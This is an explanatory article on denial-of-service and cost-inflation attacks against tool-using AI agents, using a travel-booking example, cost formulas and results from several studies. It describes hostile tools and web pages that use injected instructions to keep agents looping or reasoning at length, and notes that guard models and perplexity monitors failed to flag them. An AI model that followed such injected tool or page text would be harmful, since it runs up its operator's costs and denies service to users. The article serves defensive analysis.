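# Denial-of-service and confusion attacks on AI agents that stand between users and services

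## How an agent stands between users and services, and how service can be denied

An intermediary agent is a language model running in a loop that receives a user's request and decides which tools or services to call. Companies use such agents to book travel, answer support tickets and query databases. Every request from the user to a service goes through the agent. If a travel-booking agent stalls or calls the wrong service, its user loses access to the airline, the hotels and the payment service at once, although each is working normally.

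Denial of service means making a service unavailable or unusably slow for its legitimate users. Agents are also vulnerable to denial of wallet, in which an attacker makes the victim pay for large amounts of unwanted computation. With agents, both quite often happen by accident.

### One request, from start to finish

The example throughout is an AI travel agent, and its figures are illustrative. It has four tools (functions or outside services it can call): flight search, hotel search, payment and e-mail. The company that runs it has given it 4,000 tokens of standing instructions. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and in English one token averages about three quarters of a word.

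A user types a request for two nights in Lisbon. The text goes first to the host, the ordinary software that runs the agent's loop, keeps its history and passes calls on. The host sends the user's request to the language model along with the standing instructions. Each such request is one model call. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a structured request to use a tool, which names the tool and its inputs (flight search, Lisbon, these dates). The model cannot reach the airline itself, so the host reads the reply, calls the flight search and waits.

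The result sent back is called the tool return, and here it averages 1,000 tokens. The host adds it to the history and makes a second model call. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the host has to send the instructions, the request and the model's earlier reply again, along with the flight results. Together these form the context, which is everything the model reads in one call. The model replies with another tool request, the host carries it out, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer.

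An ordinary booking takes eight model calls and 30 seconds. In the first seven, the model might search for flights on two different days, search for hotels twice, pay for the flight, pay for the room and send a confirmation e-mail, using one tool call each time. The eighth writes the answer to the user. Together, the model and tool calls form one run. The number of calls isn't fixed. A run ends when the model stops calling tools or the host cuts it off, so if the host has no cut-off, the run continues for as long as the model keeps calling tools.

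Model providers usually charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The model rereads the retained history on every call, so a run of sixteen calls costs more than twice as much as a run of eight.

*Large Model Based Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into interaction, planning, action and memory, and one of its examples is also an assistant that plans trips. In the loop just described, the model does the planning and the host does nearly everything else. This matters for defence because the host is ordinary code that can count requests and refuse them, while the model can only be instructed to do so.

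### The standard that connects agents to tools

Most developers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect the host to each tool. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the industry standard for connecting agents to applications, and the July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Under MCP, each tool sits behind a server, which may be a program on the same machine or a remote service run by a company. The host runs a separate client for each server and decides what passes between them.

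Two features of the design affect availability. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation history stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The July version also made the protocol stateless, so each request carries everything the server needs to answer it. These choices are good for privacy and scaling, but they also mean that the hotel-search server receives a series of separate queries that each look reasonable. Its operator can count them in a log, but only the host has the history that shows all forty belong to one booking that should have ended long ago.

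The other relevant choice is who picks the tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own understanding of the context. It also recommends keeping a human in the loop. Many products ask for approval before a payment, but few ask before a search, and a runaway booking consists mostly of searches.

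### Three ways to fail and two kinds of loss

The simplest failure is overload, in which more work arrives than some part of the chain can handle, and legitimate users wait or get errors. The bottleneck may be the agent itself, the model provider's limit on tokens per minute, the hotel service's daily quota, or the employee who has to approve payments. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, includes the last case, in which an attacker can swamp an agent with actions that need human review and so use up the reviewers' time.

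In looping, a single run continues because the agent keeps searching, checking or handing the task back to itself, and each step looks like useful work. If a booking that should take thirty seconds takes ten minutes, it uses capacity that could have handled twenty ordinary bookings. One looping run is a nuisance, but an attacker can cause an overload with only a few hundred requests that loop at the same time.

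Confusion leaves the agent running but makes it misroute, repeat or abandon the task. The travel agent might send a hotel query to the wrong service, or conclude from a line in a search result that bookings are closed and tell the user so. The categories overlap, since confusion often starts a loop, but they are worth separating because they show up in different places on an operator's screen.

An attack can make the agent unavailable, cost the company money, or both. If the travel company has fixed capacity, a flood of requests makes customers wait, but the bill stops rising once that capacity is full. If its cloud provider adds capacity automatically, which MITRE lists as a mechanism attackers can trigger, customers notice nothing but the bill keeps rising. A spending cap limits the bill, but the agent stops for everyone when the budget runs out. A confusion attack can cost the company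 less than normal service, because an agent that gives up after one model call is cheap to run. A company that monitors only its spending might therefore mistake the lower bill for a good sign and miss the attack.

### Why an intermediary is exposed

Internet services have long had intermediaries. A load balancer, for example, spreads web requests over many machines. It follows fixed rules, does about the same small amount of work for each request, and does not interpret the content of pages. An agent does interpret content, is not limited to fixed rules, and does an amount of work that can vary widely between requests.

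An agent reads text from strangers, such as hotel descriptions, customer reviews, incoming e-mails and error messages. This text enters the context alongside the company's own instructions, and the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Its training leads it to give the instructions more weight, but no hard barrier separates them from the rest. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text that exploits this weakness to make a model act in ways its operator did not intend. MITRE distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives through a website, a database or another source that the model reads while working.

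An agent also decides its own next step. In conventional software, a programmer sets how many times a loop may run, or at least the condition that ends it. In an agent, the model determines whether the task is finished, using context that includes text written by strangers. An attacker can therefore prolong the run by supplying text that makes the task look unfinished, without breaking into any system.

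The agent also spends someone else's money. The travel company pays the model provider for each token and perhaps the flight service for each search, while its customer pays a commission or nothing. Whoever prolongs the run therefore doesn't pay for the extra usage. In an ordinary flood, the attacker must send traffic roughly in proportion to the damage, but an attacker can leave a paragraph on a hotel's web page without further effort.

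### Who can cause the failure

Users have the most direct access to the agent. They choose the wording of requests, attach documents, send as many requests as the company permits and can open several accounts. They cannot alter the host's code or the list of tools, and each request arrives under an account or an address, so users are the easiest source to limit. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of risks published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends quotas on how much any single source may request in a given time.

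Such quotas do little to stop the author of a malicious page or document. Someone who edits a hotel's description controls only that text, not who reads it, when, or with which model. The author usually can't watch the agent's run or adjust the text during it. But the text stays up and reaches every customer whose search returns that hotel. The host counts the resulting usage against those customers, so a per-user quota will eventually lock them out even though they did nothing wrong.

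A tool's operator controls far more than a page author. The operator writes the description that the model uses to decide whether to call the tool, and chooses the content, length and delay of each result. A hostile operator can also change the results from one call to the next in response to what the agent does, which a page author cannot do. Under MCP, a server may respond to a call by asking for more input, including text from the host's own model, before it completes the request. However, the protocol is designed to give the operator no access to the full conversation or to other servers, and the host can refuse any request. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) explained in March that its specification treats operators' descriptions of a tool's behaviour as hints, which clients must regard as untrusted by default.

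Another agent can be on either side, as a customer's assistant making the request or as a service that the travel agent calls. It has a user's powers in the first role and a tool operator's in the second, and it can keep up a conversation faster and for longer than a person would. It cannot exceed the permissions that the host grants. It may also be a victim, passing on text that it picked up elsewhere. Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious agent in a group can disrupt the work of the others. Two honest agents can also stall their work if each waits for the other to confirm.

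Sometimes an agent fails its user without anyone attacking it. For example, a flight service returns an error that doesn't show whether the fault is temporary, so the model keeps trying and getting the same error. No one has tampered with anything, so there is no account to block or text to remove. Accidental loops like this have occurred in real products, so the host must at least be able to stop a run that is making no progress without first working out whether anyone meant harm.

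### From sponge examples to agent loops

The idea of attacking a model by making it do more work predates today's agents. In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to use as much computation as possible. One method exploits the fact that some chips save time and energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros. In many neural networks, a neuron outputs zero when the sum of its inputs is negative. A sponge input leaves fewer zeros, which raises the number of operations the model has to carry out, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025). The other method exploits the fact that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the work. For example, a string of odd characters may break into many more tokens than an English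 sentence of equal length.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a later paper on the same family of attacks, reports that the 2020 attacks raised energy use and delay to roughly thirty times normal on language models whose internals the attacker could inspect. Against a commercial translation service, whose internals the attacker could not see, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. These tests used 2020 models, and each covered one pass through one model. An agent is easier to attack because a plain sentence can make the model take another step, and each step is a complete model call. The attacker doesn't need to study the chip or the neurons.

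In 2023, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi23, tested what happens when injected text makes ChatGPT call a plugin (the forerunner of today's tools) repeatedly, and found that the chatbot entered a loop. In *LLM Apps*, his short post about the test, he did not think ChatGPT's users had much to fear. They paid a flat subscription, so the cost fell on OpenAI, and they could press a button to stop the loop. It also seemed to stop on its own after ten calls in one turn, a limit he inferred from a few attempts. He was more worried about automated services that read untrusted data and call tools in the background.

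That worry is still justified. The protections he found were a person watching, a cap on calls and a company able to absorb the cost, and the agent loop itself includes none of them. When a travel agent processes e-mailed requests overnight, nobody is watching to stop it. A cap of ten tool calls would have allowed the ordinary booking, which took seven, but somebody has to set it.

The standard lists of risks were slower to cover denial of service against agents. OWASP's list for language-model applications used to have an entry on denial of service, which the 2025 edition widened into "unbounded consumption", according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The new entry covers denial of wallet and cites the sponge-examples paper, but it describes an application that lets its *users* demand too much computation. It ranked tenth of ten. In the edition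 that OWASP (2026) released in August, it ranks sixth, according to both Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP checked its experts' opinions against thousands of recorded incidents for this edition, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it moved the entry up because of the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem, so the rise does not measure how often such attacks happen.

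MITRE's catalogue comes closer to describing attacks on an agent that stands between users and services. It lists denial of service against AI systems separately from "cost harvesting", which covers attacks meant to run up the victim's bill. In March 2026 MITRE divided cost harvesting into floods of cheap queries, small numbers of expensive ones, and *Agentic Resource Consumption*, in which injected text or poisoned tool data leads an agent to make needless tool calls or repeatedly delegate work to itself. MITRE grades this last technique "Feasible", below "Demonstrated" and "Realized", while direct prompt injection has the top grade. The "Feasible" grade seems cautious given Rehberger's loop, although no one reported financial harm from his test.

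Both organisations define the harm by the resources an attack uses. An injected sentence that makes the travel agent drop a booking after one model call leaves the customer without a flight, but it fits neither definition because it uses almost no resources.

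## Calculating what one request can cost

An operator can estimate the input cost of a run from the size of the starting prompt, the average size of a tool return and the number of model calls. The model's output and any tool fees are extra. The number of calls usually matters most because the host resends the whole history with each one.

### Why a long run costs so much more than a short one

Let P be the starting prompt, T the average tool return and N the number of model calls, all for an agent that makes one tool call between model calls and a host that keeps every return. The first model call reads P tokens. The next reads P + T, the one after that P + 2T, and the last reads P + (N−1)T. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, a study of denial of wallet in agents, add up the calls as follows:

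cumulative input = N·P + N(N−1)/2 · T

The model reads the starting prompt once per call, so N·P grows in proportion to the number of calls. It reads the first return in all N−1 later calls, the second in N−2, and so on down to the last, which it reads once, for a total of N(N−1)/2 reads, or roughly half of N squared. Doubling the calls therefore roughly quadruples the number of return tokens the model reads, because there are twice as many returns and it reads each one twice as often on average.

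For the travel agent, P is the 4,000 tokens of standing instructions (the user's request is too short to matter). An ordinary booking takes eight calls with 1,000-token returns, which makes 32,000 tokens of instructions and 28,000 of returns, or 60,000 in all. If something keeps the agent going for forty calls and the returns average 3,000 tokens, the instructions come to 160,000 tokens and the returns to 2.34 million, for a total of 2.5 million. With five times as many calls and three times as much text in each return, the agent reads about 42 times as many tokens. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, which is also the input price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the ordinary booking costs $0.12 and the runaway one $5.00.

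Forty calls would be far too many for booking two nights in Lisbon, but research and coding agents routinely make 30 to 50 or more tool calls in a session, according to *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026). An operator therefore has to know what is normal for its own product before it can interpret a call count.

A model's context limit eventually ends such a run, but very late. Anthropic's recent models accept up to a million tokens, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token throughout. With 3,000-token returns, the travel agent would reach that limit at about its 333rd call. By then it would have read a total of 167 million tokens, at a cost of $334.

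### What caching takes off the bill

Few operators pay the full rate for all of this input, because most of the input to each call repeats the input to the previous one. With prompt caching, providers save the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store tokens for five minutes and 10% of the normal price to read them back. Some of its models have lower reading rates, such as 5% for Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI charges similar rates on GPT-5.6 and later models and stores the tokens for at least 30 minutes.

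If caching works on every call, the host pays once to store each token, then pays the low rate each time the model rereads it. The table applies Sonnet 5.5's rates to the travel agent's input only.

| Model calls | Average return | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 60,000 | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 116,000 | $0.23 | $0.08 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 940,000 | $1.88 | $0.29 |
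| 40 | 3,000 | 2.5 million | $5.00 | $0.78 |
| 333 | 3,000 | 167 million | $334 | $36 |

The runaway booking now costs 78 cents, about 21 times as much as the ordinary one. By lowering the price per token, caching has cut the bill by 84% and halved the ratio, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of calls.

Cached reads can make up most of a real bill. In exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, a developer of coding agents charted a routine programming conversation that cost $12.93. Cached reads made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. Cost curves differed widely across 250 randomly sampled conversations. The post attributes much of the variation to the number of model calls, since the cost of cached reads depends on the length of the context multiplied by the number of times the model reads it. In the coding tests in *Harness or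 Model?* (2026), cached reads were 58% to 65% of the cost on Claude Opus 4.8 and about half on GPT-5.5. That study initially counted cached tokens twice and had to correct some totals that were overstated by a factor of 4.8 to 7.7. Anyone building a cost monitor could easily make the same mistake.

Lumer and colleagues measured how much caching saves by running more than 500 research sessions on GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each caching method with a version in which a random identifier at the start of the prompt prevented any reuse. With the best method for each model, caching cut costs by between 41% (Gemini) and about 80% (GPT-5.2). Their agents had 10,000 tokens of standing instructions, so there was a lot of unchanging text to reuse.

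An operator may be missing the caching discount without knowing it. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 of them, the agent gave its usual answers, and the fault showed only in the bill or the usage figures. A typical cause was a clock time near the start of the prompt, which made every prompt differ from the last. In one project, a component that rebuilt the instructions on every turn raised costs by about 75%. Summarising or cutting old messages to save tokens can also interfere with caching, because it changes the start of the prompt, and OpenAI's cache can't match anything after the first change.

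An attacker could break the match on purpose. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* explains that the cache covers tool descriptions first, then the standing instructions, then the conversation. If a tool's operator changes its description during a run and the host passes on the new version, nothing after the change matches. A tool that takes six minutes to answer has the same effect on a five-minute cache. If this happened before every call, the host would pay the storage rate on all 2.5 million tokens of the runaway booking, or $6.25. That is eight times the price with working caching and more than the price without caching.

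Users have less power to prevent cache reuse. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes attackers who keep rewording the same request so that it never matches a stored one, and recommends watching for a sudden fall in the cache hit rate, for example from 40% to 2%. Rewording stops separate requests from sharing stored work, but work can still be reused within one run because each step repeats the earlier history.

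### What an attacker can enlarge

Zhang, Xia and colleagues sort attacks by whether they increase the input the host keeps, the output the model generates, or the number of calls.

When an agent resends earlier input with each call, the cost of a long text depends as much on when it arrives as on its size. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte research PDF about 125,000. If the travel agent's first search returned such a PDF, the model would read it in each of the 39 remaining calls, adding $9.75 at the full input price. The same PDF in the last return would add 25 cents. An attacker who can place only one long text would want the agent to find it early.

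On Sonnet 5.5, output costs $10 per million tokens and input costs $2. Suppose a tool return leads the model to write 2,000 tokens in each of the forty calls, instead of the usual 100 or so. That output costs 80 cents. The host also sends earlier replies back with each call, so the model reads a further 1.56 million tokens, which cost $3.12 without caching. Long replies also take longer to generate, and a monitor that checks only the size of tool returns can miss them.

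Of the three, the number of calls affects the cost most. Doubling the returns in the runaway booking to 6,000 tokens each would nearly double its input, to 4.84 million tokens, but doubling the calls to eighty would nearly quadruple it, to 9.8 million. More calls can also mean more tool fees. Anthropic charges one cent per web search, so a run with 39 searches would cost another 39 cents, equal to half the cached model bill.

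### How long runs use up capacity

Besides costing money, a run occupies a place in the system until it ends. Little's law, a theorem from the study of queues, states that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* explains it with a supermarket. To use illustrative numbers, if 100 customers arrive per hour and each stays for half an hour, there are 50 in the shop on average, whether they arrive evenly or in bursts.

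If the travel agent receives two requests a second and each run lasts 30 seconds, 60 runs are open on average. If 5% of the requests last 20 minutes instead, the average duration rises to 88.5 seconds and the number of open runs to 177. The slow 5% account for 120 of them. The number of customers hasn't changed, and a chart of requests per second would look normal.

If the company has room for only 100 open runs, it can't reach 177. It can finish only about 1.13 requests a second while two arrive, so the queue grows by more than 3,000 an hour. Little's law no longer gives a fixed answer, because it describes long-run averages and this queue never settles. These runs may also cost little, since an agent that spends most of its 20 minutes waiting for a slow tool uses few tokens but still takes up one of the 100 places.

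### Denial of wallet before agents

Security researchers worked out the financial side of denial-of-service attacks for an earlier technology, serverless computing. A company uploads small functions, such as one that resizes a photograph, and the cloud provider runs them on demand and charges for the time they take. The provider adds machines as requests arrive, so a flood of requests produces a large bill instead of an outage.

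*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines the attack as deliberately and continually triggering such functions on a large scale until the bills exhaust the victim's finances. The phrase had already appeared in blog posts and an OWASP report. The idea goes back at least to 2008, when Christofer Hoff wrote a blog post about "economic denial of sustainability" (cited in *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures*, 2025).

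Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack, so they calculated the damage from the providers' price lists. Their example was a function that takes about three seconds to shrink a phone photograph. If 1,000 machines each called it 2,000 times an hour, the victim would owe roughly $40,000 after a month. They thought slow attacks like this, which they called leeches, would be more effective than a flood, because rate limits would not catch them and the traffic would look like a growing customer base.

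The attack takes about 1.4 billion requests, each of which costs the victim a few thousandths of a cent. Against an agent, 8,000 runaway bookings at $5 each would do the same damage, about $40,000. If caching works and lowers the cost of each booking, it would take about 51,000.

Kelly and colleagues also pointed out that time limits and request limits turn denial of wallet back into denial of service, much as a spending cap does for the travel agent.

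### What hostile tool returns cost in tests

Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured what happens when the attacker controls the results of a tool that the operator has already approved. In most of their tests, the attacker could change only those results, not the user's task or the tool's name or description, and the model decided for itself whether to call the tool. In one of the six methods, the attacker controlled three tools and also altered their descriptions. The main data set has 243 runs, including benign ones, over six model families: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3 235B, Nemotron 120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Several of these models are now old.

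Their amplification factor is the total input the model reads during a session divided by the input of the session's first call. The highest value was 14,293, for a run on Mistral Large.

The researchers could price 78 sessions, nine of them benign, by applying the providers' list prices to the recorded tokens. The set includes a few runs on other models. Of the 69 attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, where the researchers' own spending cut-off would have stopped them. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, while no benign session cost more than $0.025.

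| What the hostile tool did | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost | Above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded each return and prompted another call | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 | 14 |
| Varied the form and length of the padding | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 | 12 |
| Sent the agent between three tools | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 | 2 |
| Began with short returns, then lengthened them | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 | 17 |
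| Prompted long written output | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 | 1 |
| Lengthened returns on a fixed schedule | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 | 5 |
| Nothing (benign runs) | 9 | $0.01 | $0.03 | 0 |

Two of these rows rest on three sessions each, so they can't support a ranking. The prices also leave out any discount for caching.

The models differed greatly in how many turns they ran. Simple padding produced a median factor of 5,778 on GPT-4o but only 107 on GPT-4o mini. On Llama 3.3, all nine runs with this method ended within two turns, and the median factor of 40 was slightly below that of the benign runs. The same model ran longer when the returns started short, and averaged a factor of 386. Across the families and methods, the factor closely tracked the number of turns. Cutting off the recorded attacks after two to four turns shrank the gap between the more and less susceptible families from about fourfold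 to 1.5-fold.

Another of their tests also indicates that padding adds only modestly to the cost as long as it doesn't also keep the agent going. Attack and benign sessions all ran for four turns, and the prices included caching discounts. Simple padding raised the cost by 25% on the provider Groq and 31% on Mistral, while the scheduled attack raised it by 19% and 24%. The returns that started short added nothing measurable.

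A small test with GPT-5.5, a newer model, illustrates the formula. The agent had to retrieve a three-page document, and the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to some of the returns. When they padded only the first return, the next three model calls each read about 404 extra tokens. When they padded every return, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then to 1,214. This growth produces the squared term in the formula. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared.

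All eight sessions in this test completed the task, and the padding did not make the agent take any extra steps, so a user would have noticed nothing. The researchers discarded the token counts of two sessions because of unexplained jumps. At $2 per million tokens, the padding cost about half a cent in the worst case. The test is good evidence that an unwanted return is still billed, but it doesn't show that a newer model would keep going for as long as the older ones did.

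### A ratio of thousands and a bill of a few dollars

A factor of 14,293 sounds far worse than a cost of $3.40, mostly because the factor is measured against a small baseline. That baseline is the agent's first call, which contains only the instructions and the request, so any run that uses tools will read many times that amount. The benign runs had median factors of between 1 and 55, depending on the model, and one reached 209. By the same measure, the travel agent's ordinary booking has a factor of 15 and its runaway booking has a factor of 625, although the runaway booking reads only 42 times as much as the ordinary one.

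A short starting prompt inflates the factor further. If the travel agent had 100 tokens of instructions instead of 4,000, the factor for the runaway booking would be 23,440, even though the booking would cost slightly less, at $4.69. The factor is useful for comparing runs that start from the same prompt, but it doesn't measure how much money is at stake. It also isn't comparable to the 658-fold increase that Zhang, Xia and colleagues quote from *Beyond Max Tokens*, which compares the output of attacked and benign runs. In dollars, their most expensive attack session cost about 136 times as much as their most expensive benign one.

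Whether a few dollars per run matter depends on how many runs the attack reaches. At two requests a second, the travel company would handle 172,800 a day. If all of them were ordinary bookings, model input would cost about $6,400 a day with caching and $20,700 without it. If 5% of them, or 8,640, turned into forty-call runs, the daily cost would double to about $12,800 with caching and triple to about $62,900 without it. One malicious user would struggle to send that many such requests a day unnoticed, but a malicious paragraph on a popular hotel's page could reach that many customers.

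Much smaller attacks put small operators at risk. A developer with a monthly cap of $100 can pay for about 2,700 ordinary bookings with caching, but about 128 runaway bookings would use up the same budget and stop the agent until the next month.

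## How a hostile tool or document keeps an agent working

The cost of a run depends more on the number of model calls than on anything else. After each call the model decides whether to make another, so an attacker who wants a long run has to influence that decision repeatedly. Researchers have done this in fairly simple ways: a tool that withholds its result until the agent completes a series of steps, tools that refer the agent to one another in a loop, errors that prompt a retry, and web pages whose instructions lengthen everything the agent does afterwards. Some texts also make the model reason for longer within a single call.

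### Why an agent keeps going

Suppose the travel agent calls its flight search and, instead of flights, receives a message that the first of six verification steps is complete and the second requires another call. The user wants flights and the tool has them, so one more call seems to bring the agent closer to getting them. At each step, the model compares the small effort of another call with giving up on a task that looks partly done.

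Neither the model nor the history keeps a running count of tokens or dollars unless the host adds one to the history. The model also can't check whether the steps are necessary. In common MCP set-ups, neither the host nor the model can see the code inside a tool, according to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025). An elaborate procedure isn't proof of bad intent either. Dong and Lu (2026) point out in *Clawdrain* that many real services require several rounds of verification before they release data.

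### A result withheld behind required steps

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made ordinary tools hostile without changing their names or final results. They changed the text shown to the model and the rule for releasing the result. The altered tool also requires a step number and a long sequence of numbers written out in full. If both are correct, it reports progress and requests the next step. After the last step, it returns the genuine result.

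Models tend to abbreviate a long sequence, for example by giving only its first and last numbers. The tool then returns an error that requires the full sequence, and it does not advance the step number. The model has to write the sequence again in full, and the failed attempt stays in the history. The error encourages a retry because it gives exact instructions for succeeding.

The researchers searched for effective wording with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many small changes and spends more effort on the promising ones. They tested the result on six models: Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, a DeepSeek version of Llama 70B, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. The 464 user requests came from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL, and each needed a single tool. The agent was simulated, and its tools returned fixed placeholder data.

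On the BFCL requests, Mistral Large wrote 87 tokens on average without the attack and 57,255 with it, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase was about 66-fold, for Seed-32B on ToolBench. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, more than Mistral Large, but its ratio was lower because it wrote 1,298 without the attack.

Most users would still have received their answer. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent went through the long procedure and then completed the task. This happened in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the attack, the agents completed 84% to 100% of the tasks. A hand-written version of the hostile text, with no search for better wording, still produced 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per request, but its success rate was 50% to 89%. An attacker can therefore cause long runs without the search, though the search makes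 the attack succeed more often.

The attack also slowed other work on the same machine, a server with eight H200 GPUs. An ordinary workload running alongside the attacked requests lost about half its speed on average, and between 35% and 66% in individual tests. GPUs keep the intermediate results for each unfinished text in a memory area called the key-value cache. Peak use of the cache rose from below 1% to between 35% and 74%, which left less room for other requests. A company that runs its own models would bear this slowdown directly. If it rents them, the provider has to manage the crowding and the company pays for the extra usage.

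### What monitors and caps achieved

Zhou and colleagues tried three kinds of monitoring. The first was a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and can catch the gibberish used in some attacks. The hostile text scored between 11 and 15, far below the alarm thresholds of 39 to 94 that the researchers had derived from ordinary tool descriptions. The second was self-monitoring, in which they asked the model whether it should abort its own behaviour. For the third, they gave the full record of the run to Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, two models that check conversations for unsafe content. Self-monitoring and the guard models each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

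The same monitors often flagged a different attack, which distracts the model with an irrelevant puzzle. The verification steps, by contrast, looked like part of the user's task, and a list of numbers is not unsafe content. The researchers recommend developing a monitor that compares the number of calls with a normal run, but they did not test one, so these results are little evidence of how well it would work.

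They also tested hard limits on the tokens or tool calls in a session. The limits bounded the worst-case cost, but the attack's success rate remained high for most models, because the hostile procedure used as much of the allowance as it could and still delivered the result. Suppose the travel company stops every run after 20 model calls. An ordinary booking takes eight, so a hostile flight search can use the other twelve and still return the flights in time for the agent to finish the booking. With returns of 1,000 tokens, the agent would read 270,000 tokens instead of 60,000, 4.5 times as many. The booking would go through without triggering an alarm. The cap still limits the loss on each request to an amount the company can calculate in advance.

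### Tools that refer to one another in a circle

Tools can also keep an agent working by sending it in a circle, which has no last step, whereas a withheld result eventually arrives. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 simple tools for *Overthinking Loops in Agents*. Three have the agent repeat a piece of text and call again. Five form a chain from analysis to finalisation, and the last sends the agent back to the first. The remaining six add side tasks, such as researching the history of the problem, and then restart the cycle.

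Some of these tools' descriptions present them as a required first step for any request, which can lead an agent to call them when it doesn't need them. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens*, by contrast, begins only after the agent has a real reason to call the tool.

The researchers added the 14 tools to Qwen-Code, a real coding assistant that already had 44 legitimate ones. They gave it seven programming problems that every model could normally solve and allowed up to 1,000 turns per session. The table shows averages per problem.

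| Model | Tokens normally | Tokens under attack | Increase | Time normally | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× | 176 s | 449 s |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× | 82 s | 2,260 s |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× | 77 s | 727 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× | 222 s | 1,580 s |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× | 89 s | 925 s |

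At the illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, GLM-4.6's average of 33.8 million tokens per problem would cost about $68 without caching. On one problem it used 123 million tokens, 971 times the normal amount. Several runs reached their limits without producing an answer.

In a simpler agent with 100 randomly chosen legitimate tools, the largest increase was 14.6-fold. The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, most models stayed about as accurate while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On the programming test HumanEval, three models fell below 10% accuracy. The researchers suggest that programming involves repeated checking, and each check gives the tools another chance to divert the agent. An operator who tracks only answer quality might notice the attack on a coding agent but miss it on one that answers questions.

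The hostile tools often did at least as much damage when they were mixed with legitimate ones. With GLM-4.7 on HumanEval, the increase was 7.6-fold when the agent had only the hostile tools and 14.6-fold when it also had the 100 legitimate ones. Lee and colleagues think legitimate calls break up the repetition and make it less obvious. If so, a rule that looks for the same call twice in a row would miss much of it.

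The NoWait method shortens a model's reasoning by blocking words such as "wait" and "hmm". Shortening each step doesn't help much when the extra tokens come from the number of steps. In a test with NoWait, DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15.4 times its normal tokens on a set of mathematics problems.

In Qwen-Code, 14 of the 58 tools were hostile, so the experiment doesn't show what one hostile tool among many would do. The researchers also left out OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models, because testing them might have broken the companies' terms of use.

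### Instructions that lengthen every later step

An attacker can slow an agent down with a web page, without controlling a tool. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates a two-stage attack on agents. The attacker first places a short string in something the agent reads, such as a product page or an e-mail, which leads it to open a page that the attacker owns. That page contains a hard problem and instructions that make the model reason at greater length from then on. The host keeps the page in the history, so the model rereads the instructions before every later step, and the extra work continues after it has finished the problem.

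The researchers used two stages because hosts often cut or summarise cluttered web pages, which could destroy a long text. A short string is more likely to survive, and the attacker can make the second page tidy enough to arrive whole.

The tests covered a shopping agent, an e-mail agent and an agent that operates a computer, with 50 tasks in each setting. With Llama 3.1 70B, a shopping task took 325 seconds instead of 30, and the model wrote 9.7 times as much reasoning. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the time rose from 18 seconds to 170. Across the main tests, the models wrote 5 to 11 times as much reasoning, and accuracy stayed within sampling error of normal. If 5% of the travel agent's requests slowed down from 30 seconds to 325, the company would need room for about 90 open runs instead of 60.

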